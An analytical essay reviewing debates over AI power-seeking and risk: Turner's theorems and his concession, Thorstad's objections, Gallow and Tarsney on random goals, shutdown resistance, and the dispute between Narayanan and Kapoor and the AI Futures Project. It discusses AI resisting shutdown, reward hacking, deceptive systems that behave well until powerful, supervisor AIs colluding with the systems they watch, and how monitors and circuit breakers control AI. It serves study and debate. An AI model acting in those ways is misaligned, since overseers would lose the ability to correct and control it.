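Goal Pursuit would still not be enough for Carlsmith's argument, because it doesn't specify how much power an agent would pursue. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, for example, but few people rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

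The distinctions are sound, and many statements of instrumental convergence blur them. But Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If companies deployed thousands of kinds of agent and one in a thousand was disposed to take over, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be false and Carlsmith's premise could still be true. Many agents that each wanted a moderate amount of power might also disempower people together. Instrumental convergence was supposed to support predictions about agents in general, though. A defender who instead predicts that a few unusual agents will seek power needs evidence that someone will build them.

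Defenders often try to supply that evidence by pointing to ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system that earned points in a boat-racing game by steering in circles instead of finishing the race. A system may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Thorstad discusses an agent that had learned to open chests with keys but, once keys were plentiful, kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

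Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and that some will escape notice, but he denies that they show enough misalignment to make a system dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not a threat. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to humanity's disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people stand to lose. He finds no existing example that comes close, and he thinks language models' moral understanding makes such extreme errors less likely.

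Bales and colleagues suggest, on the contrary, that a very capable system whose motives differed even slightly from ours might resemble a genie that grants wishes too literally. The tea example can support either view. Suppose a system counts the disempowerment of humanity as losing 1,000 points and each cup of tea as gaining one. If cups after the hundredth add nothing, it will never accept the loss. If every cup adds a point, it will accept the loss for 1,001 cups. So a ceiling on how much a system values something can keep a small error in that value from being disastrous. Neither side has shown which kind of goal training would produce.

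### What Turner's theorem proves

Informal arguments have left many people unconvinced that agents will seek power, so theorists have tried to prove it. Most later theorems build on the one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021.

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, so an agent with a γ near 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gives the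 agent the most discounted reward possible.

Thorstad explains the theorem with an example from the original paper. An agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down, and each choice is permanent. Each room has a lower and an upper state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one after a single step, though it can return to it later. The left-hand room therefore offers more possible futures than shutdown, and the right-hand room offers more than the left.

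Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − reward in the state itself)

They subtract the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in the better of two states, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. A very patient agent in the lower state of the left-hand room averages about 0.58, because it can collect the upper state's reward only every other step.

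These figures depend on the choice of rewards. If only shutdown carried a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" reward functions by rearrangement. They take any assignment of rewards to states, or any probability distribution over such assignments, and consider every way of swapping the rewards among the states. Option A counts as better than option B for most reward functions if at least as many rearrangements favor A as favor B.

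Suppose a single prize is either in the shutdown state or in one of the four states inside the rooms. Shutdown is the best choice in only one of these five arrangements. If the rooms had ninety-nine states in total, shutdown would be the best choice in one of a hundred.

The general result has two parts. First, if the futures available from one state include a relabeled copy of those available from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power for most reward functions. Second, if two actions lead to regions the agent could not otherwise reach, entering the region with more futures is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown leaves the agent only one future, so most reward functions favor avoiding it.

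All of this concerns agents that act optimally. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

### Whether avoiding shutdown means seeking control

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem in the case for catastrophe, one of which he calls premise shifting. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument needs agents that try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it was trying to.

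Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. Thorstad replies that nothing in their theorem supports this conjecture. Power, as they define it, is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that position in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

This objection succeeds against the theorem because the theorem describes a single agent, with no one else for it to disempower. When Turner first presented the results online, he acknowledged that they did not prove that power-seeking is bad for others.

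Tarsney outlines what a defender would have to add. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order, and this doesn't reduce anyone else's power. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one can be sure of the result only if the others cannot prevent it. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly competitive in such cases, but he leaves the formal proof to others.

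An AI agent that prevents people from switching it off takes a decision away from them, which gives it a small amount of power over them. This is far less than disempowering humanity, but it would make every other fault in the agent harder to correct.

### Dreamland and the counting of states

Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, meaning that it has no easy fix. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything in the two rooms, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. For example, if Dreamland has 100 states and the rooms have four, a single prize could be placed in any of 104 states, 100 of which are in Dreamland.

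Defenders of the theorem therefore face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers could remove the threat by telling them about it. If agents would treat Dreamland no differently from shutdown, because they notice that its sheep are much alike, then the number of states in a region does not predict what agents will do, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will avoid shutdown.

Hardly anyone would expect a capable agent to choose Dreamland for its size, so a defender of the theorem has to accept that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose. The natural fix is to count only differences that matter to the agent. A hundred ways of counting sheep would then count as one outcome, while curing a disease and building a city would count as two. That would restore the difference between shutting down and staying active, but it requires an assumption about what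 agents care about, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption.

A commenter on an AI safety research forum had noticed a related problem. The same world can be redescribed so that each state also includes a record of everything the agent has done, and in some of these descriptions every state has the same power.

The objection is weaker as a practical claim. Dreamland shows that one way of counting fails, but it does not give developers a method they could use on a real system. A threat may be durable even if the theorem does not explain why.

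### From possible goals to learned goals

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each state in the left-hand room at 2 and each state in the right-hand room at 1. It will shut itself down. If the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, the agent would enter the right-hand room instead. But the possibility of that swap doesn't affect what the agent does, because it acts on the values it has.

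The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and the theorem gives no reason to think so. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those two actions would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

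The objection identifies the theorem's most serious gap, since designers and training methods do not choose goals at random. Defenders have two ways to respond. One is to cite the 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any decision-making process that is retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the process toward other outcomes. Even an agent that samples a few plans at random and takes the best one can qualify. For retargetable processes, most of the possible settings lead to power-seeking. This answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but the result is still about most possible settings, and developers choose settings deliberately.

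In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took training into account by considering only the reward functions that fit an agent's behavior in training. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any of these functions. In unfamiliar situations, most of them can favor avoiding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Thorstad argues that AI systems generalize as people do. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because what they learned about theft covers the new case. He is right that the assumption is implausible, but rejecting it doesn't show that what a system learns about theft will also cover a chance to escape human control, which training may represent badly or not at all.

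Thorstad adds that a superintelligent agent would not need to learn morality anywhere near perfectly to conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. Many safety researchers reply with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. On this view, an agent might know what people consider right and not care. In their survey, Bales and colleagues report an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues answer that history offers examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection.

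Bales and colleagues come close to Thorstad's view when they say in their survey that what matters is whether power would serve the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. They advise defenders of the argument to say more about which goals AI systems are likely to acquire, or to explain why those goals might be close to arbitrary.

### What follows from random goals

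Two other philosophers have asked how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Given any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if only one protects her survival. Thorstad's 2024 paper lists the few general tendencies Gallow did find: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

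Gallow discussed a draft on a forum with readers from the safety field. One objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later, and that more control over the future would be very valuable for the vast majority of random goals. Gallow answered that two effects oppose each other. If one early move allows four complete plans and the alternative allows only one, the larger number of plans makes the agent, Sia, more likely to choose the first move. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes her less likely to choose it. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

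He also explained that the tendencies may be slight. When he wrote that Sia was biased toward one of N choices, he meant only that its probability was higher than 1/N. So a tendency to leave less to chance would not be a reason to think she would probably eliminate people. Eliminating them might even reduce her options, because other thinking beings create choices to make. Thorstad uses this last point against the idea that an agent wanting to keep its options open would disempower humanity.

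Bales and colleagues object that Gallow draws desires at random from all possible ones, which is not how real systems will get their goals. Gallow answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to the thesis, and he invited critics to propose a better one. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone, but it has less force against someone who expects the danger to come from a particular training method.

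Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad. His formal model replaces the board-like world with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. His random agent maximizes expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that favors no outcome in advance. The table gives his results for a choice between two positions in the tree.

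| What makes one position more powerful | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the other offers, and more | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position |
| It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | It is practically certain to choose the more powerful position |
| It offers a relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position |
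| It extends a relabeled copy of the other's range in every direction | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position |

Survival fits the first row. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it also has other choices. Money and computing power come close to the second row if they help with every goal. An agent will also take some risk to reach such a position. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney concedes that the proofs behind the first two rows are fairly elementary, but he values them because they bring survival, information and resources under one principle.

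Most real choices don't fit any of the four rows, because each option closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11. Nobody can say which position gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

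The exception is an agent that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every randomly chosen agent would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. Whether instrumental convergence has much predictive value therefore depends partly on how fast AI would advance, which is also disputed. An intelligence explosion might give one system a good chance at such power. Tarsney observes that in a world of many competing systems, even the most powerful has no realistic chance of gaining it, and trying is risky.

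Tarsney's result comes closer to establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit than the earlier theorem does, but it doesn't establish it. He assumes that agents care only about outcomes and have no objection to seizing power as such. An agent that wanted people to remain in charge would lose something by taking over, however well it then used its control. Tarsney admits that such aversions would rule out certainty about what an agent will do. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like power as to dislike it, so agents might still tend toward power on balance. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

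Tarsney thanks Thorstad for comments on earlier versions of the paper, so Thorstad had seen the argument. Thorstad's June 2026 paper discusses Gallow in two places but doesn't mention Tarsney's reply.

### What Turner conceded

The most damaging criticism of the theorem from within the safety field came when Turner first presented his results. The safety researcher Richard Ngo objected on a forum that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that the best possible policy in a world like ours would be impossibly complex, and that we could learn nothing about real agents from it. The best possible human brain for reproductive success, for example, might contain vast amounts of knowledge from birth, but nobody would study it to understand people.

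Turner defended his method as a useful simplification, like the physicist's spherical cow, in which one starts with an idealized case and then asks which differences from the real world matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that he had been very wrong to disagree with Ngo, and that this serious error had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, rather than about the best policy for a reward function.

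He explains on his website that the paper mistakenly treated a reward function as a statement of what the agent wants. In practice, reward is a signal that adjusts the system during training, and what the system comes to want, if anything, is a separate question. The abstract of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) originally described agents pursuing "the objectives we specify for them", but the later text says only "their objectives".

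This is a considerable retreat from the abstract of his doctoral thesis, where Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggested that an agent "would very probably resist correction". He still regards the sequel on retargetable processes as better suited to realistic agents. By September 2024 he was also less pessimistic about technical alignment, and saw misuse by people as the larger part of the remaining risk.

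Thorstad's June 2026 paper does not mention the concession. It presents the theorem as Turner and colleagues published it, and says that many of the same remarks should apply to the results that extend it. The concession would have supported Thorstad's argument, since Turner's note separates what training rewards from what an agent pursues, and the objection about rearranged rewards depends on much the same distinction. Thorstad's 2024 version explicitly distinguished the function that training rewards a system for optimizing from whatever the system learns to optimize internally, but the 2026 paper omits that discussion. The concession would also have led him to the form of the theorem that its leading proponent still accepts. That form concerns an agent's internal goals, so it is harder to refute by pointing out that rewards are not values.

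### Shutdown on request

Thorstad's other June 2026 paper also discusses resistance to shutdown. Anyone who worries about a dangerous AI system has to explain why people could not switch it off. Defenders usually appeal to instrumental convergence again, arguing that a system cannot achieve its goals if it is off.

Thorstad distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. In the same way, an AI agent might prefer to keep running and still prefer to shut down on request. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong and that continuing might be disastrous, and it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a new reason to comply. The claim that shutdown would be difficult just when a catastrophe was coming therefore requires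 assuming that agents misunderstand such requests or care very little about them, and Thorstad finds no adequate defense of that assumption. Experiments have found that some current systems resist shutdown in some conditions, but he considers this evidence too limited to support conclusions about catastrophes.

The distinction works well for an agent that would cause a catastrophe by mistake. Such an agent learns something new from a request to stop, and it will stop if it cares about the harm. The distinction doesn't help with an agent that understands the harm and accepts it to achieve its goal, because that agent learns nothing new from the request. Agents of this second kind may be rare overall, but they would make up a much larger share of the agents about to cause a catastrophe, because agents that cared about the harm would usually have avoided causing it.

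## Whether AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies

The harm an AI system with dangerous goals could do depends partly on what people have let it run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand important work to AI slowly and to stay in control as they do. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, by coincidence two weeks after "AI 2027". Later that year Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who had worked on "AI 2027", replied on his team's behalf in the AI Futures Project's "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology".

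### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In calling AI normal, they describe today's AI as a tool and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence gives a poor picture of its effects. They also predict that these effects will take decades to unfold, and recommend that people stay in control of AI, which they say is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

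They present the essay as a worldview. It describes what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities, and leaves out military AI. They also state their main background assumption, that AI resembles past technologies closely enough to expect the same patterns unless specific evidence shows otherwise. A critic can therefore dispute the analogy or offer evidence that AI will depart from those patterns.

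### Where the delays arise

The prediction depends on distinguishing the steps between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion depends on many such decisions. Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. The table gives his examples, along with delays that he and Kapoor describe.

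| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | The cost of computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable performance, unwritten knowledge inside firms, and the cost of experiments |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
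| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations, social norms and laws |

Because a breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Thorstad's case against explosive growth, by contrast, would fail if software improved explosively.

Safety concerns cause much of the delay where mistakes would be serious. The two had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex system, which Epic sold to hospitals, was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,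 so its test results depended partly on doctors having already recognized the disease.

A product also needs to work nearly every time. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what AI can do and what it does dependably the capability–reliability gap. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent and it cannot correct them, it will finish the whole task correctly only about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 95 percent of the time. Tests of isolated skills can hide this problem, and they often measure what AI does best. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam tests recall of legal knowledge far more than the judgment a lawyer uses to prepare a filing.

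Real-world experience can close the gap, but slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data for further improvement, but this took more than two decades because a failed trial could kill someone. Other knowledge exists only in the heads of a firm's employees, so AI developers may have to repeat the process in each sector or even each firm. New scientific and social knowledge may require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, and societies will not allow AI developers to run as many of these as they like.

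Organizations need time to adapt to a technology even when it works. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station to have much effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, changed how they hired and trained workers, and gave those workers more autonomy. People also move to new tasks as machines take over old ones, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that most of the economy could become automated at once.

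They think the early figures for AI fit this history. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. The economists who ran the survey estimated that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours implies that people were about a quarter more productive while using AI, so the total effect was small mainly because they used it so little.

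### Control without full alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to analyze power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool that adds to human power.

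Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They see a danger that greater capability could give AI systems more power, and that more power could end human control. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which would make even a very powerful system act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into preventing the gain in power.

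Their confidence that this is possible depends on another prediction, that AI will seldom do much better than people using AI. They think most real tasks, unlike chess, do not reward rapid calculation. The outcome of an election, for instance, depends partly on chance, and they believe good human forecasters already predict it almost as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

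People could then control AI without approving its every action or trusting it completely. Auditors could test a system before and during its use, and monitors could call in a person when it behaved strangely. Engineers could limit its access to what its task requires, have simpler, more reliable systems oversee it, and build in circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of such control, in the way that a lot of factory work now consists of supervising machines.

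Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary caution would also filter out badly misaligned systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. A deceptive system is harder to filter out, since it would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect it. Ordinary caution can therefore protect people against the most dangerous kind of system only if this detection works.

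### Why they oppose drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor advocate resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Their proposals include stronger defenses for critical infrastructure, early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more research on how criminals actually use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations through licenses, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

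Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments could enforce restrictions on AI models only by becoming more and more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. If only a few models remained, a flaw in one would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about AI escaping control.

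They admit that the two worldviews conflict over whether to spread AI widely. Doing so would strengthen society if AI is a normal technology, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to promote competition and open models cautiously while preparing to change course. This advice works only if the signs of danger appear early enough, because no one can recall a model that has been widely downloaded.

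### Who sets the pace of adoption

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project object that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital had to buy, install and approve a sepsis detector, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. They think AI spreads so easily because it is general and in some ways similar to a person, so a lawyer can use it much as they would use a paralegal.

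Alexander's team cites evidence from several professions. One study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62 percent used AI to write code, and in a survey of government employees, 51 percent used it daily or several times a week. The team also cites reports that officials may have used a chatbot to work out the American tariffs of April 2025, though the government denied this.

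These figures answer part of the essay's argument by showing that an institution's caution does not always limit what its members do. But they measure how many people use AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had asked how much people use it and for what. The two argued this point further in "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology," published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

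The gap between 76 and 12 percent suggests that the two surveys measured different things. Checking a drug dose once with an AI system could count as using it for "clinical decisions." Neither figure shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of an AI system's answer, which would be a better measure of the risk.

Alexander's team also disputes that hours of use are the right measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. This objection addresses the essay's premise, because a technology people use briefly can still shape important decisions. The objection is weaker for productivity, which depends on how much of the work changes.

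The most important point from Alexander's team concerns the use of AI by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Little prevents an AI company from using its newest model in its own research, so the delays in hospitals and law firms hardly apply there. If such research made AI far more capable, the company could use that AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the technology. They excluded military use from their argument. Alexander's team points out that the American military depends on the same companies that build civilian AI, and that governments may therefore hesitate to restrict them.

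### Whether AI could learn from less experience

Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can manage after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Alexander and his colleagues infer that self-driving cars took decades mainly because AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same skill. They see no reason later systems couldn't match or surpass human data efficiency. If they do, the decades-long feedback loops described in the essay would reflect a temporary weakness of AI.

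In a comment on the post, a reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles wrote that human learners may have an advantage besides data efficiency. To turn right, a rider has to push the handlebars briefly to the left, yet beginners do this without being taught or noticing. The reader suspected that evolution had already supplied most of the skill, which an AI system would have to acquire some other way, and that lessons only helped people apply it to a new machine.

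Data efficiency is relevant to the essay's premise about learning, but proving that a system is safe is a separate task. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, however quickly the system learned. With a large fleet or a good simulator, the engineer can finish those trials sooner. Neither helps much when a single trial is slow, as in a study of whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years.

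Alexander's team treats social knowledge as a skill like any other and asks how much an efficient learner might extract from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. Such a learner might well pick up much of firms' unwritten knowledge. It would have more trouble learning the effects of untried policies, and the essay's point about experiments on society is mainly about these.

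Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a further assumption in the essay, that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is in wide use. Companies could instead train AI on tasks they can check in the laboratory, such as programming, and the resulting skills could carry over to other work. If they do, AI could improve for several rounds before most firms had adapted to the first. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that the economic effects would come slowly, but institutions would then face a much more capable technology than the one they had prepared for.

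Neither side predicts a discontinuity in AI self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander's team agrees that nothing in its model is discontinuous, but remarks that a mountain face can be continuous and still too steep to ski down. Calling the change "gradual" therefore does not distinguish their positions, and they need to compare rates, as the growth models of self-improvement do.

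### Intelligence, size and power

Alexander's team responds to the complaint that intelligence has no single scale by citing a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines", which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define, since a snake may be forty feet long and six inches wide, and a balloon may fill a large space but weigh little. Yet anyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart and Einstein were both clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though nobody can settle which of the two was more intelligent.

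This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, but it does not address the essay's proposal to analyze power instead, because a mind could reason far better than ours and still lack money, machinery or permission to act. Alexander's team suspects that the question of definition matters little, because Narayanan and Kapoor eventually discuss dangerously capable systems.

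The more serious disagreement is over whether human performance is already near a limit. Alexander's team notes that "superforecasters", whom the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified through formal testing, surpassed the best forecasters of the 1980s, and that better ways of combining forecasts later improved on the superforecasters' results. Humans did not evolve to predict elections, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had already reached the maximum possible accuracy.

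In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the best illustration of how the two sides talk past each other. They had compared AI with trained people using modern tools, including AI, and they expect both to improve. They had never claimed that biology fixes human ability. They had also argued that forecasting, unlike chess, does not give a decisive advantage to whoever can calculate most. They accept that the limit on forecasting can move, since better polls make better forecasts possible. The argument about evolution is therefore aimed at a premise they don't hold, though the history of forecasting does show how easily people can mistake the current best for the limit.

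The clarification makes their prediction harder to refute and less reassuring. A person who copies every answer from an AI system will perform as well as the system, so "people with AI" can keep up even when the people contribute nothing. The essay acknowledges that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. To control a system, people must be able to tell when it is wrong, and equal scores would not show that they can.

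### Control against a capable opponent

Alexander and his colleagues support the essay's control methods as an early measure to gain time, but doubt that these methods would work against a much more capable system. They borrow a joke from computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everyone else. Good passwords stop everyone else, but an organization facing Mossad has to worry about whether its own employees are loyal. Alexander's team regards alignment as the AI equivalent of employee loyalty.

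The analogy assumes that AI would become as resourceful as an intelligence service, but Narayanan and Kapoor say people need not let this happen. They would give such a system few permissions and little money, whereas Mossad has the backing of a state. The objection therefore assumes that their first line of defense has already failed, though it does show that they cannot rely on ordinary cybersecurity as a second.

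Two of the team's smaller points answer the essay more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, but the supervisors might also be misaligned and cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to test AI before relying on it. In July 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". X quickly withdrew the chatbot, then soon put it back into service. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but a large company had released a product to millions of people without catching an obvious fault, which is the kind of mistake competent owners are supposed to avoid in the paperclip example.

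The team also says that most safety researchers do not want nonproliferation as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it. Most proposals restrict the largest companies or rely on treaties between governments, and many exempt open-source projects. Such rules would not necessarily increase the power of a few companies. The essay's objection applies mainly to licensing regimes and bans on open models, and is weaker against a treaty under which the leading developers all slow down.

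### Speculative and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have not yet happened.

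Alexander's team replies that the distinction is a matter of degree. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and hidden facts, such as a leader's present intentions, could change those estimates greatly. The team adds that the essay treats the erosion of social trust as a real concern, although nobody has a precise model of that either. The reply addresses the essay's premise directly and is a successful argument against any rule that sets aside speculative risks as a class.

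The team also compares Narayanan and Kapoor with people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. This comparison is less fair. Narayanan and Kapoor never tell governments to ignore misalignment, and the team acknowledges that it is interpreting their advice. They recommend more research, monitoring and defenses that would help whether or not misalignment proves to be a serious threat. They reject using subjective probabilities to justify restrictions on freedom. Their approach seems adequate for a case like the asteroid, where astronomers had seven years to refine a 2 percent estimate. With AI, the decisive observation might come only after a system had gained power.

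The sixth objection concerns risks that are decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe what would come after the advanced AI their essay covers, and say that doing so now would be like predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander's team guesses from this analogy that the two have a delay of 50 to 100 years in mind. It replies that people today wish earlier generations had acted sooner on climate change, public debt, antibiotic resistance and housing. This answers their refusal to look further ahead, but not their policy proposals, which include a good deal of preparation now. The team describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies" and endorses many of their proposals, including transparency rules and incident reporting.

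### Why a middle ground is hard to find

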